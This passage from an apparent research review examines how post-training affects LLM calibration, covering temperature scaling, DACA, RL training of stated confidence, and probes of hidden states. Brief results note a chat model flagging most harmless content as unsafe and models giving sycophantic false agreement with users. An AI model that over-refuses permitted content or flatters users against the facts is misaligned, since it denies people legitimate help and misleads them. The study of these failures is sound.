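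In a follow-up, *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at how the answer probabilities develop from layer to layer. When the base and chat models agreed, their intermediate probabilities stayed similar and mainly the final confidence differed. When they disagreed, the probabilities separated sharply at some middle layer. The paper's method, Dual-Align, uses both kinds of question. Where the models diverge strongly, it compares how each model's support for its answer is spread over the remaining layers and chooses a temperature that makes the two patterns more alike.

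For Gemma 3 27B on MMLU, the ECE was 0.238 before correction, 0.168 with DACA, and 0.052 with either Dual-Align or a temperature fitted to labels. Each correction uses a single temperature, so DACA's higher error came from a poorly chosen temperature. The same experiments support DACA's exclusion of questions on which the base and chat models disagree. For Llama 3.1 8B, matching final probabilities on all questions lowered the ECE only from 0.108 to 0.103, while DACA lowered it to 0.078.

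### Training the model again

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* attributes overconfidence to preference collapse, in which training shrinks minority preferences. It argues that this effect also occurs in multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is correct.

The paper then examines when calibration can be restored without losing accuracy. It defines the target model as the most accurate model with an ECE of zero. Models less accurate than the target are in the "calibratable regime" and can be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while more accurate models are in the "non-calibratable regime", where some calibration error is unavoidable. In the paper's illustration, the target is 60% accurate, and a model with 50% accuracy could have an ECE anywhere from 0 to 0.2.

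The second regime is hard to reconcile with what rescaling can do. Suppose a very accurate model is right on 85% of the questions where it answers A. On all of those questions, it could report 85% for A and divide the remaining 15% among B, C and D according to how often each is right. If it did the same for its other three answers, it would be perfectly calibrated and just as accurate. The threshold can therefore only describe what a given network and training method achieve. The recalibrated model would also have at most four levels of confidence in its answers, so perfect calibration requires little of how a model ranks right and wrong answers.

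Calibration-aware fine-tuning trains the chat model on the correct answer letters for 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA. On other questions from these datasets, it lowered the ECE of a DPO-trained Llama 3.1 8B from 0.195 to 0.024 and raised its accuracy from 62% to 64%. Temperature scaling with a single temperature lowered the ECE to 0.113. A second version of the fine-tuning also trains on the text of the questions and adds a penalty for calibration error. It raised accuracy to 83%, with an ECE of 0.090.

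Supervised fine-tuning on labelled questions can make a chat model well calibrated again. Because fine-tuning also changes the model's answers and can teach it new facts, this result doesn't show that the original chat model had kept information about which of its answers were likely to be right.

### Better scale, same ranking

In 2026, several studies that rescaled confidence also reported how well it ranked right and wrong answers. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) asked six chat models whether to flag about 1,400 pieces of content as unsafe. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and tested it on the other half, over 20 random splits. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo 2 7B to 9.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, and they reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. At a temperature of 9, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.62. The temperatures vary too much for one correction to work for all chat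 models, even on a single task.

With only two options, temperature scaling can't reorder the items, so the models were exactly as good at selective prediction as before. Their uncorrected ECE would also have been a poor guide to choosing among them:

| Chat model | ECE before scaling | Error rate on all items | Error rate on the most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.127 | 32% | 25% |
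| Gemma 2 9B | 0.168 | 17% | 8% |

OLMo had nearly the lowest ECE of the six models, but discarding the less confident half of its answers cut its error rate by only about a quarter, compared with half for Gemma.

Temperature scaling doesn't correct a model's bias towards one answer. It lowers Llama's confidence, but Llama still makes the same mistakes. Llama flagged 85% of the harmless items as harmful and missed only 8% of the harmful ones. Its confidence was well calibrated on the harmful items (ECE 0.03) and very badly calibrated on the harmless ones (ECE 0.73).

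Rescaling also fails to improve ranking when a model's probabilities are too low. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models experimental results from biology and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737. But their probabilities averaged below 50%, although half of the hypotheses were true, and their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast. Platt scaling brought their calibration close to that of a model trained specifically for the task, but it left AUROC unchanged because an increasing function preserves the order of the probabilities.

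These two models resemble model B, with useful rankings and badly scaled probabilities. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a case closer to model C. Luo, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with verifiable rewards and asked it to state its confidence. On questions of the kind it had trained on, its stated confidence averaged 1.00 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong. The researchers then looked for a confidence threshold above which its answers to medical exam questions would be 75% accurate, but the best they could reach was 66.6%. Temperature scaling compressed the stated confidences into the range from 0.38 to 0.62 but left the best accuracy at 66.6%.

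The same team compared two ways of training the model to give better confidence estimates. One rewarded a low Brier score, and the other rewarded ranking right answers above wrong ones. On questions similar to the training data, the Brier-trained model had an ECE of 0.05 and the ranking-trained model 0.24. But the Brier-trained model was worse for selective prediction, with an average error rate as coverage varies of 0.51 compared with 0.44, even though the two models had similar overall accuracy.

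### Carrying a correction to new questions

Most of these corrections used labeled questions like those in the test. Someone who deploys a chat model often can't do that, because users ask about subjects for which nobody has collected labels. A correction can fail on those subjects even if the model still tends to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

A map that lowers confidences of 0.99 to 0.9 and 0.85 to 0.5 repairs model B's calibration on the original questions. In a harder subject, B might give half of its answers at each confidence level and get 70% right at the upper level and 30% at the lower. Its AUROC would then be 0.70, close to the original 0.74, but both repaired confidences would be too high by 0.2, so the ECE would rise from 0 to 0.2.

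*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* fits one temperature per model on the 3,000 labelled questions, then tests it on new questions from the same three datasets and on ARC-Challenge, which the fit did not include.

| Chat model | ECE on the same datasets | ECE on ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 → 0.060 | 0.085 → 0.022 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with DPO | 0.195 → 0.113 | 0.121 → 0.068 |
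| Mistral 7B | 0.201 → 0.080 | 0.132 → 0.099 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 → 0.067 | 0.133 → 0.116 |

The temperature transferred well for the first two models. On ARC-Challenge, it removed only a quarter of the error for Mistral and an eighth for OLMo, even though OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge both contain multiple-choice questions about school science. ECE has no sign, so the table doesn't show whether the temperature corrected too little or too much on the new questions.

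The ATS experiments involved a bigger change, from general instructions to factual questions. A single temperature usually carried over poorly. It removed 9% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's ECE on MMLU and 1% of Qwen-7B-Chat's on TriviaQA, but 57% of Llama-2-13B-Chat's on TriviaQA. Kadavath and colleagues' success with a temperature of 2.5 on three evaluations is the best result of this kind, and later evidence suggests they were somewhat lucky in their model or tasks.

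Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter base model, using only trivia questions, to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. On arithmetic, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.928 and a Brier score of 0.194. When the training also included arithmetic, the AUROC was 0.987 and the Brier score 0.042. Most of the model's ability to rank its answers had therefore transferred from trivia to arithmetic, but the scale of its probabilities had not. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the trivia-trained version gave low scores to nearly everything, and its AUROC was only 0.606.

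Igoe and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They trained a classifier on two areas of biology and tested it on a third. Its calibration transferred but its discrimination did not, and it kept between 26% and 70% of the improvement in Brier score. They note that calibration probably transferred because exactly half of the hypotheses were true in every area. A classifier that had learned to give probabilities around 0.5 would be about right on average in any area.

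A fitted temperature seems to carry over to new questions when they are about as hard as the ones used to fit it. Before relying on one in an unfamiliar subject, a user would need at least a rough idea of the model's accuracy there.

### What a good fit can show

A map fitted on labels can bring ECE to zero even when the score is uninformative, by giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy. Recalibration had nearly this effect on the code models. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* reports an extreme case in which training a chat model on the calibration penalty alone brought its ECE close to zero but reduced its accuracy to 25%, the level of random guessing.

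A low ECE after fitting therefore can't show that the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score after fitting is more informative, because it can be compared with that of a constant forecast. On MedMCQA, GPT-4o's ECE was 0.212 before correction. If it was overconfident at every level, its accuracy was at most 79%, since confidence can't exceed 1, and a constant forecast would have a Brier score of at least 0.167. After DACA, GPT-4o had a better score than that, about 0.15, so its confidence did help separate right answers from wrong ones.

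The same comparison can track a model through post-training. In the DACA experiments, Luo and colleagues corrected three versions of Llama 3.1 8B from successive stages and tested them on MedMCQA:

| Stages completed | ECE before → after | Brier score before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.149 → 0.046 | 0.237 → 0.213 |
| The above and DPO | 0.251 → 0.054 | 0.282 → 0.212 |
| The above and verifiable rewards | 0.252 → 0.060 | 0.282 → 0.212 |

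DPO made the uncorrected scores much worse, but a single temperature removed all of the added Brier loss. If the three versions were about equally accurate, their confidence was also about equally informative after correction. This is good evidence that DPO and the verifiable rewards mainly changed the scale of this model's confidence. However, a rise in accuracy could have hidden some decline in how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. The comparison also begins after supervised fine-tuning, so it can't show whether that stage removed information from the base model.

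## Training experiments that track ranking as well as calibration

Several training experiments from 2026 measure ranking directly with AUROC instead of inferring it from Brier scores. In most of them, researchers train copies of one model in different ways on the same data and test every copy on the same questions. Differences between the copies therefore come from the training, although each copy's AUROC still depends on which questions that copy gets wrong.

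### Three ways of training Qwen3-4B

In *Know When You're Wrong*, researchers at Amazon trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small chat model, with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO. Each copy trained for 1,600 steps on the same 35,000 examples from seven tasks. The researchers calculated confidence from token probabilities. On the four tests with fixed answer labels, confidence was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all the labels. On the three tests with free answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct, and confidence was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

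| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, all seven tests | AUROC, label probability | AUROC, probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 0.795 | 0.822 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 0.857 | 0.910 |
| GRPO | 81% | 0.135 | 0.809 | 0.778 | 0.851 |
| DPO | 81% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 0.791 | 0.777 |

GRPO did not change the average AUROC, with small gains on the free-answer tests and a loss of 0.05 on AG News, a test of sorting news articles by topic. DPO lowered the average because its AUROC on GSM8K fell from 0.773 to 0.629. Without GSM8K, the average was 0.812 before DPO and 0.811 after. The preference pairs for GSM8K and TriviaQA were unusual because the rejected response was always an empty string, so DPO never contrasted a right answer with a wrong one for those tests.

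Supervised fine-tuning clearly improved the ranking of right and wrong answers, but ordinary chat training would probably not have this effect. The training data included solutions labelled right or wrong, which taught the model to judge its own answers. All the copies were trained on these labels, but only cross-entropy loss is lowest at a probability of 0.7 when the chance of being right is 0.7.

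ECE fell after GRPO and DPO even though the models stayed overconfident. Nearly all confidences were close to 1, so ECE was close to the error rate and any gain in accuracy lowered it. On the four tests with fixed labels, GRPO cut the average error rate from 18.0% to 14.5% and ECE from 0.165 to 0.139. As a share of the error rate, ECE rose from 91% to 96%.

According to *Know When You're Wrong*, Qwen3's developers had already used GRPO to finish its training, so the GRPO copy shows only the effect of additional GRPO training. The experiment can't measure any loss of ranking that occurred earlier, between the base model and the released chat model.

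### Order among probabilities that round to 1

The same experiment shows saturation clearly. The researchers sorted the GRPO copy's answers on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, into ten equal groups by confidence. In nine of the groups, the average confidence rounded to 1.000, but accuracy rose from 72% in the lowest of the nine to 99% in the highest. The AUROC was 0.819 with the unrounded probabilities and would have been about 0.63 if they had been rounded to three decimal places.

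Saturation also made thresholds hard to use. The researchers let each model look up documents for a TriviaQA question whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up from 25% to just 31% for the starting model, but from 2% to 84% for the copy with supervised fine-tuning. When each model looked up about a fifth of the questions, however, accuracy rose by similar amounts, 7.9 points for the starting model and 8.3 for the fine-tuned one. The better ranking helped a little, but most of the practical difference was in the scale of the confidence scores.

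### Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary tasks

Supervised fine-tuning without self-assessment labels has no consistent effect on ranking. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers six models that the researchers fine-tuned for translation, question answering or mathematics. They tested 12 confidence scores, based on token probabilities or agreement between samples, and measured ranking by the prediction-rejection ratio. This ratio compares the gain from rejecting the least confident outputs with the gain from rejecting the worst ones, so 1 is ideal and 0 is no better than random rejection.

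After fine-tuning, ranking got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations of model, task and score, and better in 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of the losses and 47 of the gains. Some of the models were not really attempting the task before fine-tuning, so the comparison partly reflects their learning to do it. Between the first and last rounds of training, ranking got worse in 110 combinations, but only two of those losses were significant. These results come from task-specific training, not chat training, but they don't suggest that fitting a model to new text generally destroys the ranking.

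### Verifiable rewards: token probabilities and stated confidence

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers seems to harm ranking by stated confidence more than ranking by token probabilities. Three studies trained models this way on mathematics and reported AUROC before and after. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* tested both kinds of confidence in Qwen3-8B without its reasoning mode. *CALIBER* used two of Cohere's models. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-8B as a reasoning model.

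| Study and model | Confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Qwen3-8B | Token probabilities | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.776 → 0.749 |
| *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Qwen3-8B | Stated | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| *CALIBER*, 7B | Stated | 0.208 → 0.211 | 0.644 → 0.502 |
| *CALIBER*, 30B | Stated | 0.137 → 0.162 | 0.609 → 0.528 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Stated | 0.344 → 0.315 | 0.719 → 0.732 |

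The first AUROC in the table is the average over the five tests, not the 0.796 printed in the paper, which would make the loss look larger. After training, token probabilities ranked answers worse on four of the five tests, but the average loss of 0.027 is small, and the paper gives no margin of error. Stated confidence ranked them worse on all five.

After training, the stated confidence of the 7B model in *CALIBER* no longer ranked right answers above wrong ones, yet its ECE barely changed. Its accuracy (0.789) and ECE (0.211) add up to 1, which suggests that it stated full confidence almost every time. The training never rewarded or penalised the stated number, so nothing kept the model from settling on one value. Wang and colleagues found no such loss, so the collapse isn't inevitable. These results cover only stated confidence and don't show whether the model's token probabilities still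 separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Does rewarding accuracy conflict with calibration?

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* attributes growing overconfidence to correctness rewards. Its main evidence is positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. For token probabilities, PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362 while ECE fell. The paper defines PCE as the sum of some of the terms in ECE, which means PCE can't be larger than ECE, so the published values must come from a different calculation.

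A rough check is possible without PCE. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, accuracy and ECE imply that its average confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.85, while its accuracy rose from 49% to 60%. Accuracy therefore grew faster than confidence, which is the opposite of what the optimistic view's first proposition describes, although the model was already overconfident at the start.

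The paper also offers a proof that the two goals conflict. If right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, then making right responses more likely also raises average confidence, which makes an overconfident model more overconfident. But the proof assumes that accuracy stays fixed, and training raises it. Suppose right responses have a confidence of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.85, and half of the responses are right. Average confidence is 0.90, which exceeds accuracy by 0.40. If training makes 60% of the responses right, average confidence rises to 0.91, but it now exceeds accuracy by only 0.31. The proof therefore shows that average confidence rises, but not that calibration error does.

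The proposed remedy, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), has the model state its confidence after its answer and trains the two parts separately:

1. The tokens of the solution get a reward for correctness.
2. The tokens of the stated confidence get a reward for being close to a target. The target is a mix of whether this answer was right and how often the model's sampled answers to the same question were right.
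3. Neither reward affects the other set of tokens.

DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy. After DCPO training, the model's stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.86, 0.91 and 0.95 on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, compared with 0.48, 0.56 and 0.57 after GRPO. Stated confidence can therefore become a good guide to errors if training rewards it. The size of the gains is less certain because Wang and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.71 on MATH-500 when they ran DCPO on Qwen3-8B in their own setup.

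A small classifier fitted to the GRPO model's token statistics had an average AUROC of only 0.575. The paper draws a stronger conclusion from this result, treating it as a sign that reinforcement learning distorts the model's internal representation. But the classifier used only token statistics, and its low AUROC mostly shows that it was a poor classifier, since the raw token probabilities, one of the simplest available scores, already had an AUROC of 0.749.

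### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

Ranking can also depend on where in a response one measures confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. They trained one with supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's correct solutions, one with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and one with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and the larger model supplies target probabilities for each token.

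Their confidence score comes from the 20 most likely next tokens:

$$c = -\frac{1}{20}\sum_{v \in \text{top 20}} \log p(v)$$

When one token takes nearly all the probability, the other 19 become very unlikely and the score rises. The score isn't a probability, so it has no calibration error in the usual sense, and the study is only about ranking.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy of a vote among all solutions | Accuracy of a vote among the most confident tenth |
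|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The first column shows how well the score at the start of the response separates problems that the model's majority vote solves from those it doesn't. After reinforcement learning, the score tended to be higher for the problems it doesn't solve. On MATH-500, the largest test, the AUROC was 0.255, about seven standard deviations below chance. The AIME tests have only 30 problems each, too few to support a firm conclusion.

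An AUROC of 0.320 misleads anyone who trusts the score, but the score still carries information, since reversing the order gives 0.68, better than any other version. Applying an increasing function to the score can't reverse the order, though a user with some labelled problems could discover that it was backwards. The score also measures a narrow kind of confidence, since it depends only on how predictable the first token of the solution is.

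Li and colleagues plotted average confidence at each point in right and wrong solutions to AIME 2024 problems. After supervised fine-tuning, right solutions had higher confidence almost throughout. After reinforcement learning, the two groups had similar confidence at first and then diverged. After distillation, right solutions started with higher confidence, but wrong ones had higher confidence later.

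Li and colleagues give a formula for the AUROC of complete solutions but report no values, so the evidence on complete solutions comes from these plots and from the votes. Voting with only the most confident tenth of the solutions helped after reinforcement learning and hurt after the other two methods. The worse results after those two methods don't prove that confidence ranked the solutions in the wrong order, because the filter also cuts the number of votes from 256 to about 26. A vote among a random tenth of the solutions would have been a fairer comparison.

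Other results in the same study suggest that some ranking ability remained after distillation. On the three tests with enough data, about 37% of individual solutions were apparently right, but the most confident solution to each problem was right 44% of the time. Solutions without a usable answer may explain part of the difference. Still, the plots pool different problems, so wrong solutions could have higher average confidence overall even if right ones usually had higher confidence within each problem.

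Measuring confidence over only the reliable part of each solution helped somewhat. For the distilled model, using the first 60% of the solution raised the accuracy of the filtered vote from 53.5% to 55.0%, still below the unfiltered vote's 58.5%. For the reinforcement learning model, using the last 40% raised accuracy from 62.8% to 63.3%. The researchers chose these ranges using AIME 2024, which was also one of the four tests.

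### When ECE improves and AUROC falls

Rewarding calibration directly can still damage ranking. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with three methods that reward stated confidence for matching correctness. During training, ECE fell from 0.238–0.258 to 0.078–0.142, and the Brier score also improved. But ranking worsened, with AUROC falling from 0.708–0.735 to 0.641–0.680.

The Brier score can improve while ranking gets worse. Suppose training starts from model B, and afterwards the model gives the same answers but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well. It gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.75, and 38 of them are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.65, and 32 of them are right.

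| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 0.22 | 0.235 | 0.74 |
| After training | 0.01 | 0.206 | 0.57 |
| Model B with ideal recalibration | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

The improvement in scale outweighs the loss of ranking. A user who looked only at ECE and the Brier score would prefer the trained model to B, although a recalibrated B would have been much better than either.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the few values that models use when they state confidence. Before training, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5. Let *π<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that the model states value *i*, *u<sub>i</sub>* the expected reward for doing so, and *J* the average reward. The gradient for that value's logit *η<sub>i</sub>* is

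$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

If the model states a confidence of 0.3 only once in a thousand answers, training hardly increases that rate, even on questions where 0.3 would be the best confidence to state. The model more easily learns to move between a few common values until its average confidence matches its average accuracy. After training with one of these methods, accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

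In the final tests, however, AUROC rose for most methods. On eight mathematics benchmarks, the starting model had an average AUROC of 0.719, and the same three methods finished between 0.782 and 0.824. Of the five methods tested, only C3RL ended lower than the starting model, at 0.684. Results on eight general benchmarks followed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues don't explain why AUROC fell during training but rose in these tests. The starting ECE was also different, at 0.344, so the two evaluations must have used different questions or settings. The models may have got better at telling easy problems from hard ones, which helps on a varied benchmark, but worse at telling right from wrong answers among problems of similar difficulty.

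A clearer case is their own method, a round of supervised fine-tuning that teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence values. On the general benchmarks, which contain unfamiliar questions, this step alone improved calibration (ECE fell from 0.469 to 0.255) but made ranking worse (AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612). Following it with reinforcement learning gave a higher AUROC than reinforcement learning alone for all five methods, so starting with a wider range of values seems to help.

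One method that *CALIBER* tested on the 30B model had an ECE of 0.023, which was nearly the best. But its AUROC was 0.508, and its Brier score was 0.143, no better than the 0.142 of a constant forecast.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents that state their confidence at each step of a task. Training lowered ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. But success was rare, at 5.7% of steps, and always forecasting 5.7% gives a Brier score of 0.054, so much of the gain came from learning how often the agents fail. Training also improved ranking in the early steps, where AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.08 compared with a control.

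One training method can do well on both ECE and AUROC. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a reward defined across questions gave the best overall ranking and calibration among methods that use stated confidence. A method that rewards a low Brier score on each answer had a lower ECE than the cross-question method only on questions like those in training.

### From reasoning models to chat models

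The Qwen3-4B experiment is the closest to ordinary chat use, because the model chose a label immediately on four of its tests. In most of the other experiments, the model wrote out a solution first, so its confidence depended partly on how that solution went. A chat model doesn't have that information when it answers immediately. The results of Li and colleagues show that this matters, because the same reinforcement learning made the ranking worse before reasoning and more useful after it.

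Mathematics training can also affect a model's stated confidence on factual questions. On TriviaQA, rewarding only correct mathematics answers lowered the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.763 to 0.674 in the 7B model from *CALIBER* and from 0.597 to 0.509 in the 30B model. The AUROC stayed at 0.76 in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. Adding this kind of training to a chat model could therefore make its stated confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on unrelated subjects.

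RLHF might have different effects, because human raters can prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its truth. None of these experiments used a reward model trained on human preferences, and the DPO pairs came from answer labels. The evidence that token probabilities mostly keep their ranking therefore applies more directly to training on checkable answers than to training on human preferences.

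## Evidence from hidden states

A chat model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it passes from layer to layer, may contain information about which of its answers are right, even when its output probabilities rank those answers poorly. Researchers can search the hidden states for this information.

The claim that post-training leaves self-knowledge intact can therefore mean three things:

1. The hidden states contain information about which answers are right.
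2. A user can read that information from the output probabilities.
3. The model can report it when asked.

Information must be in a model's hidden states before it can show up in its probabilities or reports, but the model may do well on probabilities and badly on reports, or the reverse.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden state as its input and leaves the model unchanged. Training one to predict a model's errors takes four steps:

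1. Run the model on questions with known answers and record its hidden state *h* at one layer and one token, often the last token of the question.
2. Label each question by whether the model answered it correctly.
3. Fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* to these labels in the formula below, where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.
4. Test the probe on new questions.

$$P(\text{right} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

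The probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. Some researchers skip the fitting and use the direction from the average hidden state for wrong answers to the average for right ones. To probe for truth rather than the correctness of the model's own answers, researchers give the model ready-made statements and label each one true or false.

A probe could in theory learn the task from its labels without using anything the model has learned. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tests this with statements about animals. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 1.0, but only 0.50 to 0.58 when the model's weights were replaced with random numbers, so the signal came from the model's training.

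A poor result from a probe is harder to interpret, because the probe may have been trained on too few labels. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes to recognise true statements in Qwen2.5 base models. Getting halfway from chance to the best achievable score took about 8,200 labels for the smallest model and 240 for the largest.

### The truth direction before and after post-training

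In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They first mapped where the models store facts. They gave a model a false statement, such as one placing Seattle in France, and replaced the hidden state at one layer and token with the corresponding one from a true statement about Paris. If the model then leaned towards "TRUE", that location mattered for the fact.

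The maps for Llama's base and instruct versions correlated above 0.98 on all seven datasets. This somewhat overstates their agreement because Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero, so the maps match automatically wherever the replacement had little effect. At individual locations, the maps differed by up to half the scale.

Next, they trained truth probes on five sets of statements and tested them on a sixth. They also applied the base model's probe to the instruct model's hidden states. The table gives the accuracy of each combination.

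| Statements | Llama base | Llama instruct, own probe | Llama instruct, base probe | Mistral base | Mistral instruct, own probe | Mistral instruct, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81% | 95% | 96% | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| Spanish words | 97% | 95% | 99% | 84% | 84% | 89% |
| Inventors | 93% | 89% | 92% | 91% | 88% | 90% |
| Animals | 97% | 99% | 96% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Elements | 92% | 96% | 95% | 75% | 80% | 84% |
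| Science facts | 77% | 82% | 81% | 75% | 76% | 76% |
| Average | 90% | 93% | 93% | 86% | 87% | 89% |

The base model's probe worked about as well on the instruct model as the instruct model's own probe did, so the truth direction survived post-training in these two pairs. Du and colleagues also tried a version of Mistral with only supervised fine-tuning, but dropped it because its results were no better than guessing. That version was the one case that might have shown post-training damaging the signal.

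Du and colleagues also examined whether entropy neurons explain the chat models' higher confidence. These are units in the last layer that scale all the logits up or down, much as a temperature does. Of the ten clearest entropy neurons in each model, the base and instruct versions shared eight in Llama 3.1 and nine in Mistral, with nearly identical output weights. Du and colleagues conclude that these neurons do not explain the difference in confidence. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because they compared only the output weights, and post-training could still have made the same neurons more or less active.

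*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found bigger changes in how models represent truth. It trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements and tested them on sycophantic lies, in which a model agrees with a user against the facts. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The chat models still represented sycophancy, but in a direction further from the one for other falsehoods, so the probes detected it less well.

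The truth direction can also change with the prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding an instruction to judge correctness changed it, almost completely in some layers for simple factual statements. Researchers who give the base model plain text and the chat model instructions could mistake this change for an effect of post-training.

### Recognising falsehoods and recognising errors

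A truth probe can work well on prepared statements and still be useless for finding the model's own mistakes. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and represents its 30 wrong answers as true just as firmly as its right ones. The probe is tested on one true and one false statement for each question. For the 70 questions the model answers correctly, the probe classifies both statements correctly. For the other 30, it labels the true statement false, and it also labels the false statement false unless that statement is the model's own wrong answer. The probe is then about 85% accurate, but it scores all 100 of the model's own answers as equally true, so its AUROC for finding errors is 0.5.

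Testing self-knowledge requires labels based on the model's own answers. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained probes on such labels, using 16 datasets covering facts, science, mathematics and code. They report that errors were easier to predict after instruction tuning, and that the layer that predicted them best came earlier in the network. They compared models of the same size, using the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and of Qwen3-14B.

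The improvement is less consistent than they suggest. With the best layer chosen for each dataset, the average accuracy of the Llama probes rose from 68.7% to 72.5%, with gains on 11 of the 16 datasets. For Qwen, it fell from 72.3% to 72.0%, with gains on only seven. Accuracy is also hard to interpret here, because a probe that always predicts "wrong" is 80% accurate for a model that gets 80% of its answers wrong. Instruction tuning changes how often the model is right, so it can change the probe's accuracy without changing what the hidden states contain. The study is reasonable evidence that instruction tuning doesn't remove much information about correctness from the hidden states, but only weak evidence that it adds any.

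Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) used AUROC in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*. They probed the last layer of four sizes of Qwen3.5 on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, once before and once after the model's first token.

| Size | Base, before | Instruct, before | Base, after | Instruct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.602 | 0.637 | 0.610 | 0.626 |
| 2B | 0.691 | 0.716 | 0.771 | 0.730 |
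| 4B | 0.750 | 0.798 | 0.784 | 0.819 |
| 9B | 0.844 | 0.835 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Average | 0.722 | 0.747 | 0.752 | 0.751 |

Yeom and colleagues write that the instruct version was ahead at all four sizes, by 0.08 on average. But in their detailed results the average lead was 0.025, and the base version was slightly ahead at 9B. The average lead disappeared once the models had written one token. On short-answer questions these base models usually began with a line break, so they may have started working on the answer later. In the middle layers, though, the instruct versions led by about 0.1 at every size before writing anything.

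These pairs show no general loss of information about the models' own errors. But the set of errors differs for each probe, and 1,000 questions may not have given the smaller models' probes enough labels to find all of that information.

### Question difficulty

A probe trained on a model's errors may learn which questions are hard for any model. That would still count as self-knowledge, but anyone could estimate much of a question's difficulty from the question alone. A chat model has to represent the question to answer it, so finding difficulty in its hidden states gives little evidence about whether post-training preserved anything from the base model.

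Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, compared probes with classifiers that saw only the text of the question, in the form of numbers from a separate OpenAI model. They trained both on TriviaQA and tested them on unfamiliar subjects. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct:

| Questions | Probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
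| TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
| Birth years | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
| Olympic medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 |

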